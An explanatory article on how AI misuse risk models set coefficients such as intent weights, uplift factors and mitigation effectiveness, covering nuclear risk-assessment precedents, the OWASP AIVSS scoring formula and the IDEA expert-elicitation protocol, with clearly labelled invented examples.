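# Judgement-based coefficients in AI risk models: how they are elicited, checked and defended

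## What judgement-based coefficients are and why AI risk models use them

An AI risk model is a calculation that estimates how much harm AI systems may cause or make easier, usually over a year and in a unit such as dollars or deaths. A coefficient, or multiplier, is a number in the model that scales another quantity, such as the factor by which an AI assistant raises an attacker's chance of success. Some coefficients are measured, but many come wholly or partly from the judgement of an analyst or a panel of experts, because there are too few observations to measure them, or none.

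Risk models need such numbers because AI developers mostly test capabilities, while regulators and safety teams want to know how much harm to expect. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability is a source of risk, so a test score is an input to a risk model, not its output. To get from "this system can solve that security exercise" to "expected losses rise by so many dollars a year", somebody has to estimate how many people would use the system to attack, how much it would help them, and how much of the damage safeguards would prevent.

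### The risk equation

Safety engineers commonly define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Touzet and colleagues carry that definition over to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write it as a product:

Risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

SaferAI, a research organisation, has used the equation to estimate losses from AI-assisted cyber attacks. Luca Righetti has estimated the risk of a lone actor causing an epidemic. For deliberate misuse, SaferAI splits the frequency into the number of actors who try and the number of attempts each makes in a year, since AI could draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

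The intent weight belongs in the frequency term. It is the share of capable actors who would attempt harm in a given period, so multiplying the number of capable actors by it gives the number who would make an attempt. It is also called the "malice weight", but the risk papers use plainer words. Touzet and colleagues define threat modelling by the presence of an adversary who intends harm, and Murray and colleagues count "threat actors", so "intent" and "threat" are better search terms.

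An uplift factor is the ratio of a risk quantity with AI assistance to the same quantity without it. It most often multiplies the probability of success, though AI might equally raise the number of attempts or the harm from each success, and a model can hold a separate factor for each. The value without AI is the baseline. Mitigation effectiveness is the fraction by which a safeguard reduces a risk quantity, so the model multiplies by one minus that fraction. Written out, with one uplift factor and one safeguard:

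Expected harm per year = N × w × a × (p × u) × (1 − m) × H

Here N is the number of capable actors, w the intent weight, a the attempts per willing actor per year, p the baseline probability of success, u the uplift factor, m the mitigation effectiveness and H the harm per success.

### An invented example

The numbers that follow are inventions and describe no real threat. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to attempt some kind of attack, and 1 in 1,000 of them tries in a given year, once each. That makes 10 attempts. Without AI an attempt succeeds 2% of the time, which gives 0.2 successes a year, and at $10 million per success the expected harm is $2 million a year. Now an AI system triples the chance of success to 6%, and the figure becomes $6 million. Safeguards with an effectiveness of 0.5 bring it down to $3 million:

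10,000 × 0.001 × 1 × (0.02 × 3) × (1 − 0.5) × $10 million = $3 million

Changing one coefficient at a time, and leaving the rest alone, gives the following.

| Change to the invented example | Expected successes per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | $3 million |
| Intent weight 1 in 100 | 3 | $30 million |
| Intent weight 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | $300,000 |
| Uplift factor 6 | 0.6 | $6 million |
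| Mitigation effectiveness 0.9 | 0.06 | $600,000 |
| Mitigation effectiveness 0.99 | 0.006 | $60,000 |

The risk estimate is proportional to both the intent weight and the uplift factor, so two analysts who differ tenfold on intent but agree on everything else will differ tenfold on risk. Mitigation effectiveness is less intuitive, because the model uses the fraction of harm that gets past the safeguards. Raising effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the harm by a fifth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts it by nine tenths, although many people would consider 0.9 and 0.99 about the same. The safeguards cancel the uplift when u × (1 − m) equals 1, which in this example means an effectiveness of two thirds.

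In the last calculation, the safeguard halves the success rate of every attempt, as better defences at the target might. A safeguard inside the AI system, such as a refusal to answer, can remove only the risk that the AI added, because an attacker who gets no answer still has the original 2% chance of success. Removing half of the extra $4 million would leave $4 million a year instead of $3 million, and even a perfect safeguard of this kind would leave the $2 million baseline. The same 0.5 therefore gives different results depending on which quantity it multiplies.

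### Why the data are missing

Serious attacks are rare, so evidence about their rate accumulates slowly. In the example, the model predicts 0.3 successes a year. Even if all the coefficients were exactly right and successes were independent, about 74% of years would have no successes and about 22% would have exactly one, costing $10 million. No single year's loss would match the expected $3 million. The chance of five years without a success would be roughly 22% if the intent weight were 1 in 1,000, and 86% if it were 1 in 10,000. Five such years would therefore favour the lower value by about four to one, which is weak evidence for settling a tenfold disagreement. Outside the example, Murray and colleagues also describe data on harm directly linked to AI as scarce. They allow one partial exception, which is that the absence of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound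 on their rate.

AI systems also change faster than anyone can study them. An uplift study, which compares people doing a task with and without AI, measures one model at one time, and Murray and colleagues expect its result to go out of date quickly. Attack statistics do not solve this, because AI capability and the number of attacks change together, along with many other factors, so it is hard to tell how much of a rise in attacks a particular level of AI capability caused.

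Adversaries also adapt, unlike equipment such as pumps. People may well attack more often once attacks succeed more often, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this link out. If the tripled chance of success in the example also doubled the share of people who try, the expected harm would be $6 million, and an analyst who had estimated the intent weight from the years before AI would miss half of it. Defenders respond as well, which tends to reduce the harm.

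All this produces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. It differs from chance variation, which makes some years worse than others. An analyst who can only place the intent weight between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 can only place the expected harm between $300,000 and $30 million. Better evidence would narrow that range but would not reduce chance variation. Touzet and colleagues consider most of the uncertainty about advanced AI epistemic. They attribute it to the technology's short history, outside researchers' lack of access, and the way developers build these systems, by optimising on data instead of following a design that someone could inspect.

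Murray and colleagues run a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and computes the risk. The spread of the results reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the averages. "We are 90% sure that the expected loss is below X" can therefore be true when "we are 90% sure that this year's loss will be below X" is false. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates total risk where a few extreme events cause most of the damage.

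With so little data, modellers could ask experts to estimate the total risk directly. Murray and colleagues argue that narrow questions are easier to answer and that separate terms show which step contributes most to the risk, and so where a safeguard would help most. They concede that a long chain of small questions leaves out routes to the outcome that the model's builder never thought of, which an expert judging the whole outcome could consider, and that different experts may picture different attacks while answering. Breaking up the risk makes a disagreement easier to find, but whether it makes the total more accurate depends on whether the equation has left out something large, such as the attackers' response to their own success.

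### Calibrating a person and fitting a parameter

Risk modellers use "calibration" in two senses, and confusing them can make a guess look like a measurement. In the first sense, a person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about nine in ten of the events they give a 90% chance happen. Questions with known answers can test this, and training can improve it to some extent. In the second sense, more clearly called "fitting", an analyst adjusts a coefficient until the model reproduces something observed, for example by changing the intent weight until the predicted number of attacks equals the recorded number.

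Calibrating an expert and fitting a parameter to data are separate things. A well-calibrated expert can supply a coefficient that has never been checked against observations, and an analyst with poor judgement can fit a parameter correctly if the records are good. Murray and colleagues give their experts simple calibration exercises, ask each for a best guess, a low value and a high value, and then fit a probability distribution to the answers. This last step is fitting only in the mathematical sense, because the distribution is fitted to the experts' opinions and will be wrong if they are.

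In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered how far to trust calibrated people's judgements about nuclear reactors when data are lacking. They argued that such judgements can be trusted if the people making them are highly experienced with the system in question. Their example was horse racing, where the odds at the start of a race are subjective probabilities and, over the long run, agree remarkably well with the results. Bettors see race after race and learn each result within minutes, but nobody has that kind of practice with AI-enabled catastrophes.

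### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers had to assess the risk of a rare event with no record before AI researchers did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors. One adviser to the project asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

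No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt. Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors, and a record of that length without an accident rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study team therefore broke the accident into chains of smaller failures, gave each failure a probability, and combined the probabilities. Some of these came from data on the same or similar equipment and some from simple models. The team filled many of the remaining gaps with engineering opinion and, as a last resort, used subjective judgement for the others.

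Reviewers found that the study had understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had "greatly understated" its error bounds. They blamed thin data, doubtful statistics and poor treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components at once. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* study compared the Lewis review with earlier ones by the Electric Power Research Institute. It concluded that the average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and that the error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13.

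The study still identified important sources of risk. In one type of reactor, the largest contributor to the chance of a core melt was a problem with a check valve (a one-way valve), which had been dealt with in the reactors concerned by 1978. The study also gave weight to fairly ordinary problems: transients (disturbances in normal running), small coolant leaks and human error. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this ranking. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a transient, continued with coolant escaping through a stuck valve, and grew worse because operators misread what was happening. One accident cannot validate a risk model, but this one suggests that the study's ranking of causes was more useful than its absolute probabilities. Frank von Hippel, a member of the review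 group, still doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had proved.

In its next large attempt, NUREG-1150, the Commission used a formal procedure to elicit judgements. Hora and Iman (1989) describe the procedure's principles, which included choosing experts with diverse opinions and using up-to-date methods to elicit probabilities. The final version, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), covered five power plants and included the uncertainty analysis that critics had found lacking in the 1975 study. Four panels gave probability distributions for 14 issues about how an accident would progress and whether the containment building would hold, such as the pressure at which it would fail. Another panel estimated how much radioactive material would escape.

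That last calculation is similar in form to an AI risk model. The analysts expressed the release as a product of fractions, one for each stage between the fuel and the open air, and experts set the most important ones. The experts also estimated decontamination factors, which measure how much a part of the plant, such as a bank of ice, reduces the radioactive material passing through it. A decontamination factor of 10 means that a tenth of the material gets through, which corresponds to a mitigation effectiveness of 0.9.

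NUREG-1150 is a precedent for asking experts about uplift or safeguards where there is some evidence to interpret, but it offers no worked example of estimating the share of capable people who would choose to do harm. Its expert panels judged physical quantities, for which they had experiments and computer simulations to debate, and the Commission listed sabotage among the risks that its assessments could not properly quantify.

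## Defining a coefficient so that experts can estimate it

The panels for NUREG-1150 estimated quantities such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail, which has a unit and means the same thing to every engineer. The coefficients in AI risk models are rarely so well defined. If an analyst asks three experts "How effective is the safeguard?", one may estimate the share of harmful requests that the system refuses, another the share of attackers who give up, and the third the reduction in damage. Their answers will differ even if they agree about the facts, and the average will not describe any of the three quantities.

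### What a usable question fixes

A usable question fixes the population, the period, the comparison case, the conditions and the unit. The question about the safeguard could become:

> Consider people with basic programming skills who use this AI system to attempt a ransomware attack on a small company in the twelve months after its release. The safeguards work as they do today, and no other AI system of similar ability is available. Out of every 100 attempts that would succeed with the safeguards switched off but fail without AI, how many will the safeguards stop?

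| Element | Choice in this question | Why another choice would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People with basic programming skills | Professional criminals may be better at getting round refusals |
| Period | Twelve months after release | Workarounds spread over time |
| Comparison case | The same system with its safeguards off | A comparison with no AI at all would bring in the uplift as well |
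| Conditions | Today's safeguards, and no similar system available | Attackers could take a refused request to another system |
| Unit | Attempts stopped per 100 that AI would have made successful | The share of requests refused could be much higher |

A coefficient's unit is easy to get wrong. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and each attacker tries ten different wordings. If the blocks were independent, about 40% of attackers would get at least one answer. An expert who gave 0.95 as the mitigation effectiveness would be estimating the share of requests blocked when the model needs the share of attackers stopped.

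One test of the wording is whether someone who knew everything that happened that year could work out the answer without asking what a word meant. The question above passes this test only in part, because nobody can observe whether a blocked attempt would have succeeded with the safeguards off. Checking the answer would take an experiment.

Organisations use different comparison cases. SaferAI's baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI, whereas OpenAI has defined a threshold for biological and chemical misuse relative to the tools available in 2021. A developer might also compare a new model with those that anyone can already download. An uplift factor of 3 could be right relative to the 2021 tools but far too high relative to current downloadable models.

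A more detailed question is easier to answer, but its answer covers less of the risk. Murray and colleagues define each cyber scenario by its actor, target and type of attack, grading actors on a five-step scale from hobbyists to the most capable states. Their lists allow 560 combinations, far more than they could model, so they select a small set using the historical record, plausibility and how AI might help. They acknowledge that they gave up breadth to get questions that experts could credibly answer, and that the results do not add up to a total risk.

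### One broad estimate or many narrow ones

An analyst can ask for the chance that an attack succeeds, or ask about each step and multiply the answers. SaferAI splits the probability of success further than the other terms because it is the most complex. Murray and colleagues use these rules:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model covers every way in which AI could affect it.
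- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
- Leave out steps that would help the attack but that it does not need.
- Leave out steps that fail for the same reasons as an earlier step.
- Stop when choosing the sub-steps would add more error than asking about the whole step. This usually happens when there are data on how often the step succeeds but not on how attackers manage it.

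Including unnecessary steps makes the estimate too low, because every extra step multiplies the result by a number below one. Leaving out a route also makes it too low. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by deceiving an employee, with a 30% chance, or through a software flaw, with a 20% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 44%. A third route that the modeller overlooked, with a 15% chance, would raise it to 52%. Modellers can add a "leak" term to cover such routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity.

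If experts picture different attacks while estimating different steps, the product of their estimates may not describe any attack that someone could carry out. Splitting an attack into steps also takes a lot of expert time. A model with 20 parameters, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, needs 100 sets of answers from every expert. Murray and colleagues report that one model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

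SaferAI's researchers support splitting a problem into parts by citing the textbook *Uncertain Judgements*, which draws on work by O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996). They take this work to favour asking about the parts over asking for the overall distribution directly, but admit that it is old and may not apply to this kind of model.

Narrow estimates are easier to review. Murray and colleagues deliberately falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons for them, before sending the set to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three planted errors, and it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

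SaferAI has also found that experts agree more readily on narrow questions, but this agreement may hide a dispute about the model. If experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total, they disagree about the model, which the organiser chose. SaferAI replies that experts who disagree about a total may be picturing different scenarios. An analyst can find out by asking each expert for both the step estimates and the total. When an expert's total is five times the product of their step estimates, the analyst should ask what the model has left out. SaferAI hopes to run the two methods side by side but has not yet had the time or the money.

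### Counting one consideration twice

Double counting happens when the same fact raises or lowers two coefficients. In the invented example from the previous section, 10 people a year attempt an attack and 2% succeed. Suppose the police stop half of the attempts early. The 2% already counts those attempts as failures. If the expert who estimates the intent weight also leaves out the people whom the police will arrest, the number of attempts falls to 5 and the expected successes fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Each estimate is defensible on its own, but together they count the effect of policing twice.

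The same thing happens between steps when a question omits its condition. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of entering a network and, once inside, a 40% chance of reaching the data, so the overall chance is 20%. An expert asked only "What is the chance that the attacker reaches the data?" may well answer 20%, which the model will multiply by 50% again to get 10%. Murray and colleagues therefore make each probability conditional on the success of the steps before it.

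Safeguards are another common source of double counting. If people in an uplift study used the public version of an AI system, with its refusals switched on, the uplift factor already reflects the refusals. Suppose the study finds a success rate of 6% with AI and 2% without. An analyst who then removes half of the extra four points "for safeguards" gets 4%, which is too low. It helps to list considerations such as policing, refusals and the attacker's skill, and to assign each to a single coefficient before estimation starts.

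### When a multiplier breaks a probability

An uplift factor of 3 raises a baseline probability of 0.02 to 0.06, but it would raise a baseline of 0.40 to 1.2, which is not a valid probability. A multiplier applied to a probability p cannot exceed 1/p, so the limit at 0.40 is 2.5. Capping the result at 1 lets the software keep running, but it also sets the probability of success to certainty, which no expert claimed.

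Multiplying the odds avoids this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 0.40 corresponds to odds of 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Tripling gives odds of 2, and converting back gives 2/(1 + 2), a probability of 0.67. In general, multiplying the odds by k turns a probability p into

kp / (1 − p + kp)

which never exceeds 1.

| Baseline probability | Probability × 3 | After tripling the odds |
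|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 1.2 (impossible) | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 2.55 (impossible) | 0.94 |

For rare events, multiplying the probability gives nearly the same result as multiplying the odds, so a plain probability multiplier does little harm. The results diverge well before the multiplied probability exceeds 1. At a baseline of 0.30, tripling the probability gives 0.90, while tripling the odds gives a probability of 0.56. An expert who calls success "three times as likely" probably means the probability, so an analyst who enters the 3 as an odds multiplier changes the expert's estimate. The odds form is also only a convenience, because there is no general reason why AI should multiply the odds by the same amount for a beginner with a 1% chance and a professional with a 60% chance. It is safer to estimate the two groups separately.

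When a step's baseline success rate is high, there is little uplift to estimate. In their cyber models, Murray and colleagues do not measure uplift for steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, because no multiplier there could exceed about 1.18. Attempts per attacker and dollars per attack have no such upper limit, so ordinary ratios suit them. The intent weight is a share of a population, so it cannot exceed 1.

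### Asking for a ratio or for two values

An analyst can ask experts how many times more likely success becomes with AI, or ask for the probability without AI and the probability with it. A ratio is quick to give, but it leaves out the baseline the expert had in mind. Suppose one expert thinks AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, and another thinks it raises it from 10% to 20%. The first expert's ratio is 3 and the second's is 2, even though the first expects an increase of only 2 percentage points and the second expects 10. Applying the average ratio of 2.5 to the average baseline of 5.5% gives 13.75%, whereas the experts' own estimates with AI average 11.5%.

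Asking for two absolute values avoids this and makes an impossible answer immediately obvious. Murray and colleagues ask for absolute values at several levels of AI capability, defined by benchmark tasks, and derive the uplift from them. Absolute values work less well when the baseline is very uncertain. An expert may place the baseline anywhere between 1% and 10% and still be confident that AI would double it. If the analyst records separate ranges, 1% to 10% and 2% to 20%, and a simulation draws from each independently, AI will reduce the chance of success in some draws.

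The remedy is to put the baseline in the question: "If the chance without AI is 4%, what is it with AI?" SaferAI's procedure comes close to this. Its modellers first estimate the baseline from historical rates and incident reports, then show experts that background before asking about AI. Whichever form the analyst uses, reading the implied figures back to the expert can help, because someone who has just said "10 times" may reconsider on hearing that, from a 4% baseline, this means 40 successes in every 100 attempts.

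### Order-of-magnitude bands

For some coefficients even a rough percentage claims too much. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that for novel or very rare events, where historical data barely exist, assessors should choose coarse bands instead of point probabilities. A band might run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. As Murray and colleagues describe the framework, it defines likelihood levels by bands of odds, and severity levels from marginal to globally catastrophic, and combines them in a ten-level risk matrix. For the likelihood it suggests a product of three terms:

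P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The middle term resembles an intent weight, but the formula has no separate term for the number of people or attempts, so the estimate depends heavily on how the question is worded. If each of 10,000 capable people has a 0.1% chance of misusing the system in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is above 99.99%. An expert could take "the probability of misuse" to mean either figure, and the two are three bands apart.

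Tenfold probability bands suit an assessor who can tell 1% from 0.01% but not 2% from 3%. They are less helpful near their edges, since 9% and 11% fall in different bands while 11% and 90% share one. Multiplying bands also increases the uncertainty, so three terms each known to within a factor of ten give a product known only to within a factor of 1,000.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept such imprecision to cover more kinds of risk, and they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. SaferAI covers fewer kinds of risk in more detail. Bands are the better choice if most of the danger lies in pathways that nobody has modelled. If the main pathways are already known and the dispute is about how much risk they carry, SaferAI's detail is worth the narrower coverage.

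### Weights in scoring systems

Scoring tools often replace each band with a number, such as 1 to 5 for likelihood and 1 to 5 for severity, and then multiply the two scores. These numbers are ordinal, so they record only which band is higher, but multiplication also uses the distances between the numbers, which nobody has estimated.

Multiplying the scores can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose each level of likelihood or severity is ten times the one below. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. But the first risk is a hundred times as severe and a tenth as likely, so its expected harm is ten times as great. Adding the scores would give the right order here, because a scale with tenfold levels is logarithmic. If the levels had no fixed size, neither adding nor multiplying would reliably rank the risks.

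A current example comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates security flaws in AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. The score starts from C, the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for ordinary software, and adds points for the agent's abilities:

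Added points = (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T

Final score = (C + added points) × M

F is the sum of ten factors: autonomy, tools, use of natural language to control actions, awareness of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The assessor scores each factor 0 if absent, 0.5 if partial and 1 if full. T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. T describes the exploit rather than the people who might use it, so it is not an intent weight. M is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

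In one of the ten examples OWASP scores, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate results. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, but the factors add up to 6.5, so the agent's abilities add 5.0 points (7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97). The final score of 7.1 is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

OWASP warns that its scores are not evenly spaced, and tells users not to average them and to treat scores within a band as equal. That advice is sound for the output, but the formula has already added and multiplied ordinal inputs, with "partial" counted as exactly half of "full". The table below shows four of OWASP's examples recalculated with other values for "partial" and everything else unchanged.

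| OWASP example | Partial = 0.3 | Partial = 0.4 | Partial = 0.5 (OWASP) | Partial = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that spread between agents | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| Impersonation | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Corrupted memory | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Shifted goal | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 |

At 0.4, impersonation overtakes the spreading failures. OWASP's advice covers that change, since both remain Critical (9.0 and above), but it does not cover changes of severity band. At 0.3 the shifted goal drops from High to Medium, and at 0.6 the corrupted memory rises from High to Critical. The scores move by at most 0.3, so the scheme is fairly stable except near the boundaries, where users have to decide what to fix first.

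The formula has a larger effect because it fills the gap between the CVSS score and 10. If all ten factors and T equal 1, the score before mitigation is 10 whatever the flaw. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of zero, meaning no technical severity, would get 6.3 with the factors from the shifted-goal example. OWASP intends some of this, and advises restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw where the added points exceed the original score. But a user comparing two flaws in the same powerful agent will find that their scores hardly differ.

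The system can also count an agent's reach twice. OWASP asks assessors to include every system that a compromised agent can reach when they set the CVSS score, but the factors for tools and for interaction with other agents add points for much the same thing. In the example of spreading failures, setting those two factors to zero lowers the score from 9.4 (Critical) to 8.9 (High). Removing them entirely overstates the correction, because they may capture something besides reach, but the overlap is large enough to affect the severity band.

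M has the strongest effect. Strong mitigation limits every score to 6.7, so no flaw can rank above Medium, and partial mitigation limits scores to 8.3, so none can be Critical. OWASP describes the value for strong mitigation, 0.67, as a provisional figure chosen by consensus among the designers, and expects to adjust it as organisations report results. M also should not be read as one minus the mitigation's effectiveness, because lowering the score by a third does not mean that the harm falls by a third.

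Such weights may be good enough for sorting a long list of flaws into bands. OWASP is developing a decision-tree method to use alongside them. A risk model that estimates losses instead needs a quantity, such as the percentage by which requiring human approval for every action would reduce the expected annual loss from a given flaw.

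## Eliciting estimates from experts

If a security specialist simply emailed an answer to a question like that, the analyst would not know whether the number came from evidence, a guess or a misreading of the question. In a structured elicitation, the organiser recruits several people, briefs them, collects private estimates with reasons, lets them discuss their differences, and then asks for their estimates again.

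SaferAI uses the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). The protocol grew out of Australian government requests for better biosecurity decisions, and its developers have tested it mainly in ecology, public health and geopolitical forecasting. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports one such test, in which 76 people predicted 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Monitoring agencies measured 13 of them within months, so the researchers could score the predictions, which is rarely possible with AI risk models.

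### Choosing the panel

Eminence was a poor guide to accuracy in the reef trial, although organisers tend to look for the most eminent people. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise correlated significantly with accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended. Participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts. Yet when Hemming and colleagues converted everyone's ranges to 80% confidence, the men's ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and the women's 81%, partly because the women gave somewhat wider ranges.

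Averaging estimates worked better than picking individuals. After discussion, six of the eight randomly formed groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 remaining participants combined, so a panel for one set of coefficients doesn't need to be large. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people, because about a quarter of their participants dropped out between rounds.

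These results may not carry over fully to AI risk. The reef has years of monitoring data, which gave even a newcomer a sensible starting point, but no such record exists for the share of capable people who would attempt an attack. Burgman (2026), in *Risk and expert judgment*, advises making groups diverse in age, gender, background and cognitive style. A group for a cyber model should also be diverse in knowledge, because someone who has investigated real attacks, someone who defends networks, and someone who tests AI systems will each notice different mistakes in the others' reasoning.

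### Briefing and practice

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend an opening meeting and practice questions whose answers the organiser can reveal. A cyber panel might practise by estimating the number of ransomware attacks reported last year. Practising familiarises people with the format and shows them whether their ranges are too narrow. The reef trial cannot show how much such preparation helps, because everyone received the same instructions.

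The briefing can itself cause anchoring, in which a number that experts have already seen pulls their estimates towards it. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend withholding background data until the experts have made their first estimates. In SaferAI's process, Murray and colleagues instead give each expert the background on the baseline, the full risk model and information about the capability indicators before the first estimate. This is reasonable, because nobody can judge how much a system with a given benchmark score would help an attacker without knowing what the benchmark tests. But if the background includes somebody's estimate of a similar parameter, the experts may agree only because they all started from that number.

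A reasonable compromise is to give experts definitions and raw records at the start but hold back other people's estimates of the parameter until the discussion, unless an estimate is a baseline that forms part of the question.

### The four questions

For each quantity, the organiser asks four questions in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
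3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The confidence scale starts at 50% because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the true value probably lies outside their range, which people seldom believe. Experts give the range first so that they consider extreme cases before they settle on a best guess and anchor on it.

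Asking for a range before a best guess helps less than its advocates hoped. In *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 550 members of the public to give their best guess either before or after the range. Average error was lower in all nine comparisons when people gave the range first, but only by 0.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and only one of the differences was statistically significant. The order had no effect on how well people's confidence matched their results. Asking for the range first takes no extra work, but organisers can't rely on it to remove anchoring.

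The evidence is better for the question about confidence. When asked for a range they are 90% sure of, people usually give one that is too narrow. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, compared the four questions with a three-question version in which the organiser sets the confidence level. Across their studies of 21, 24 and 34 health experts and biologists, 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The four-question version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations relative to the three-question version, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be very small.

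The confidence level requested also affects how well calibrated people's ranges are. Mandel and colleagues cite Budescu and Du (2007), who found that people's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges about right and their 50% ranges too wide. Another approach is to work out a range from people's answers to a series of choices. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that does this and reports much less overconfidence with it than with eight methods that ask for values directly.

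The fourth question is awkward when the quantity is the probability of a single event, because it asks experts how confident they are in their own degree of belief. Hemming and colleagues drop it in that case. Risk modellers can often ask about a frequency instead, such as how many of 100 attempts would succeed, and keep all four questions.

### Putting ranges on the same scale

One expert may give a range with 60% confidence and another with 95%, so the organiser has to convert them to a common level before comparing them. If B is the best guess, L and U are the lowest and highest values, C is the stated confidence and T is the target confidence, then:

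New lowest value = B − (B − L) × (T ÷ C)

New highest value = B + (U − B) × (T ÷ C)

Suppose an expert's best guess for the share of attempts that succeed is 0.30, with a range of 0.20 to 0.50 and 60% confidence. To convert this to 90%, the organiser multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5:

New lowest value = 0.30 − 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15

New highest value = 0.30 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.60

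The formula assumes that the width of a range grows in proportion to confidence. At 100% it would give 0.13 to 0.63, which implies that values outside those limits are impossible. In most distributions, the last few percentage points of confidence add much more width than the earlier ones. If the expert's uncertainty followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve on each side of the best guess, the 90% range would be about 0.10 to 0.69.

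The formula works badly for quantities that are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Suppose an expert's best guess for an intent weight is 1 in 1,000, with a range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 and 60% confidence. Using the formula to widen the range to 90% confidence gives a negative lowest value. Applying it to the logarithms of the estimates instead gives a range of about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 32.

Hemming and colleagues chose the linear formula for its simplicity and used it mainly so that participants could compare their ranges. They cut off ranges at natural limits such as zero and told participants to change any rescaled range that did not match their beliefs. That last step matters if the range will go into a model. Rescaling also assumes that the stated confidence is accurate, so it carries over any overconfidence. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes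 a statistical model that corrects for it.

### Discussing and estimating again

After the first round, the organiser shows the group an anonymous chart of everyone's answers, together with their reasons. The experts then discuss them to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they do not have to agree. In the reef trial, one participant first estimated starfish density at 60 per survey tow, then corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true value was 0.14. Two of the 14 questions were ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them. A simple average of the first answers would have included such errors.

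Discussion can also create group pressure, so that people move towards the majority or a senior colleague without learning anything new. IDEA limits this by keeping names off the estimates and making the second round private. The typical reef participant changed only 3 of 13 best guesses, and the typical participant who made changes improved about two thirds of the guesses they changed. The groups' 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, while their typical width stayed the same. If people had merely copied one another, the ranges would probably have narrowed.

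But the trial had no control group, so the gain may have come from the discussion, from seeing other people's answers, or just from thinking again. Hemming and colleagues also did not compare anonymous estimates with named ones, so they could not measure the effect of group pressure.

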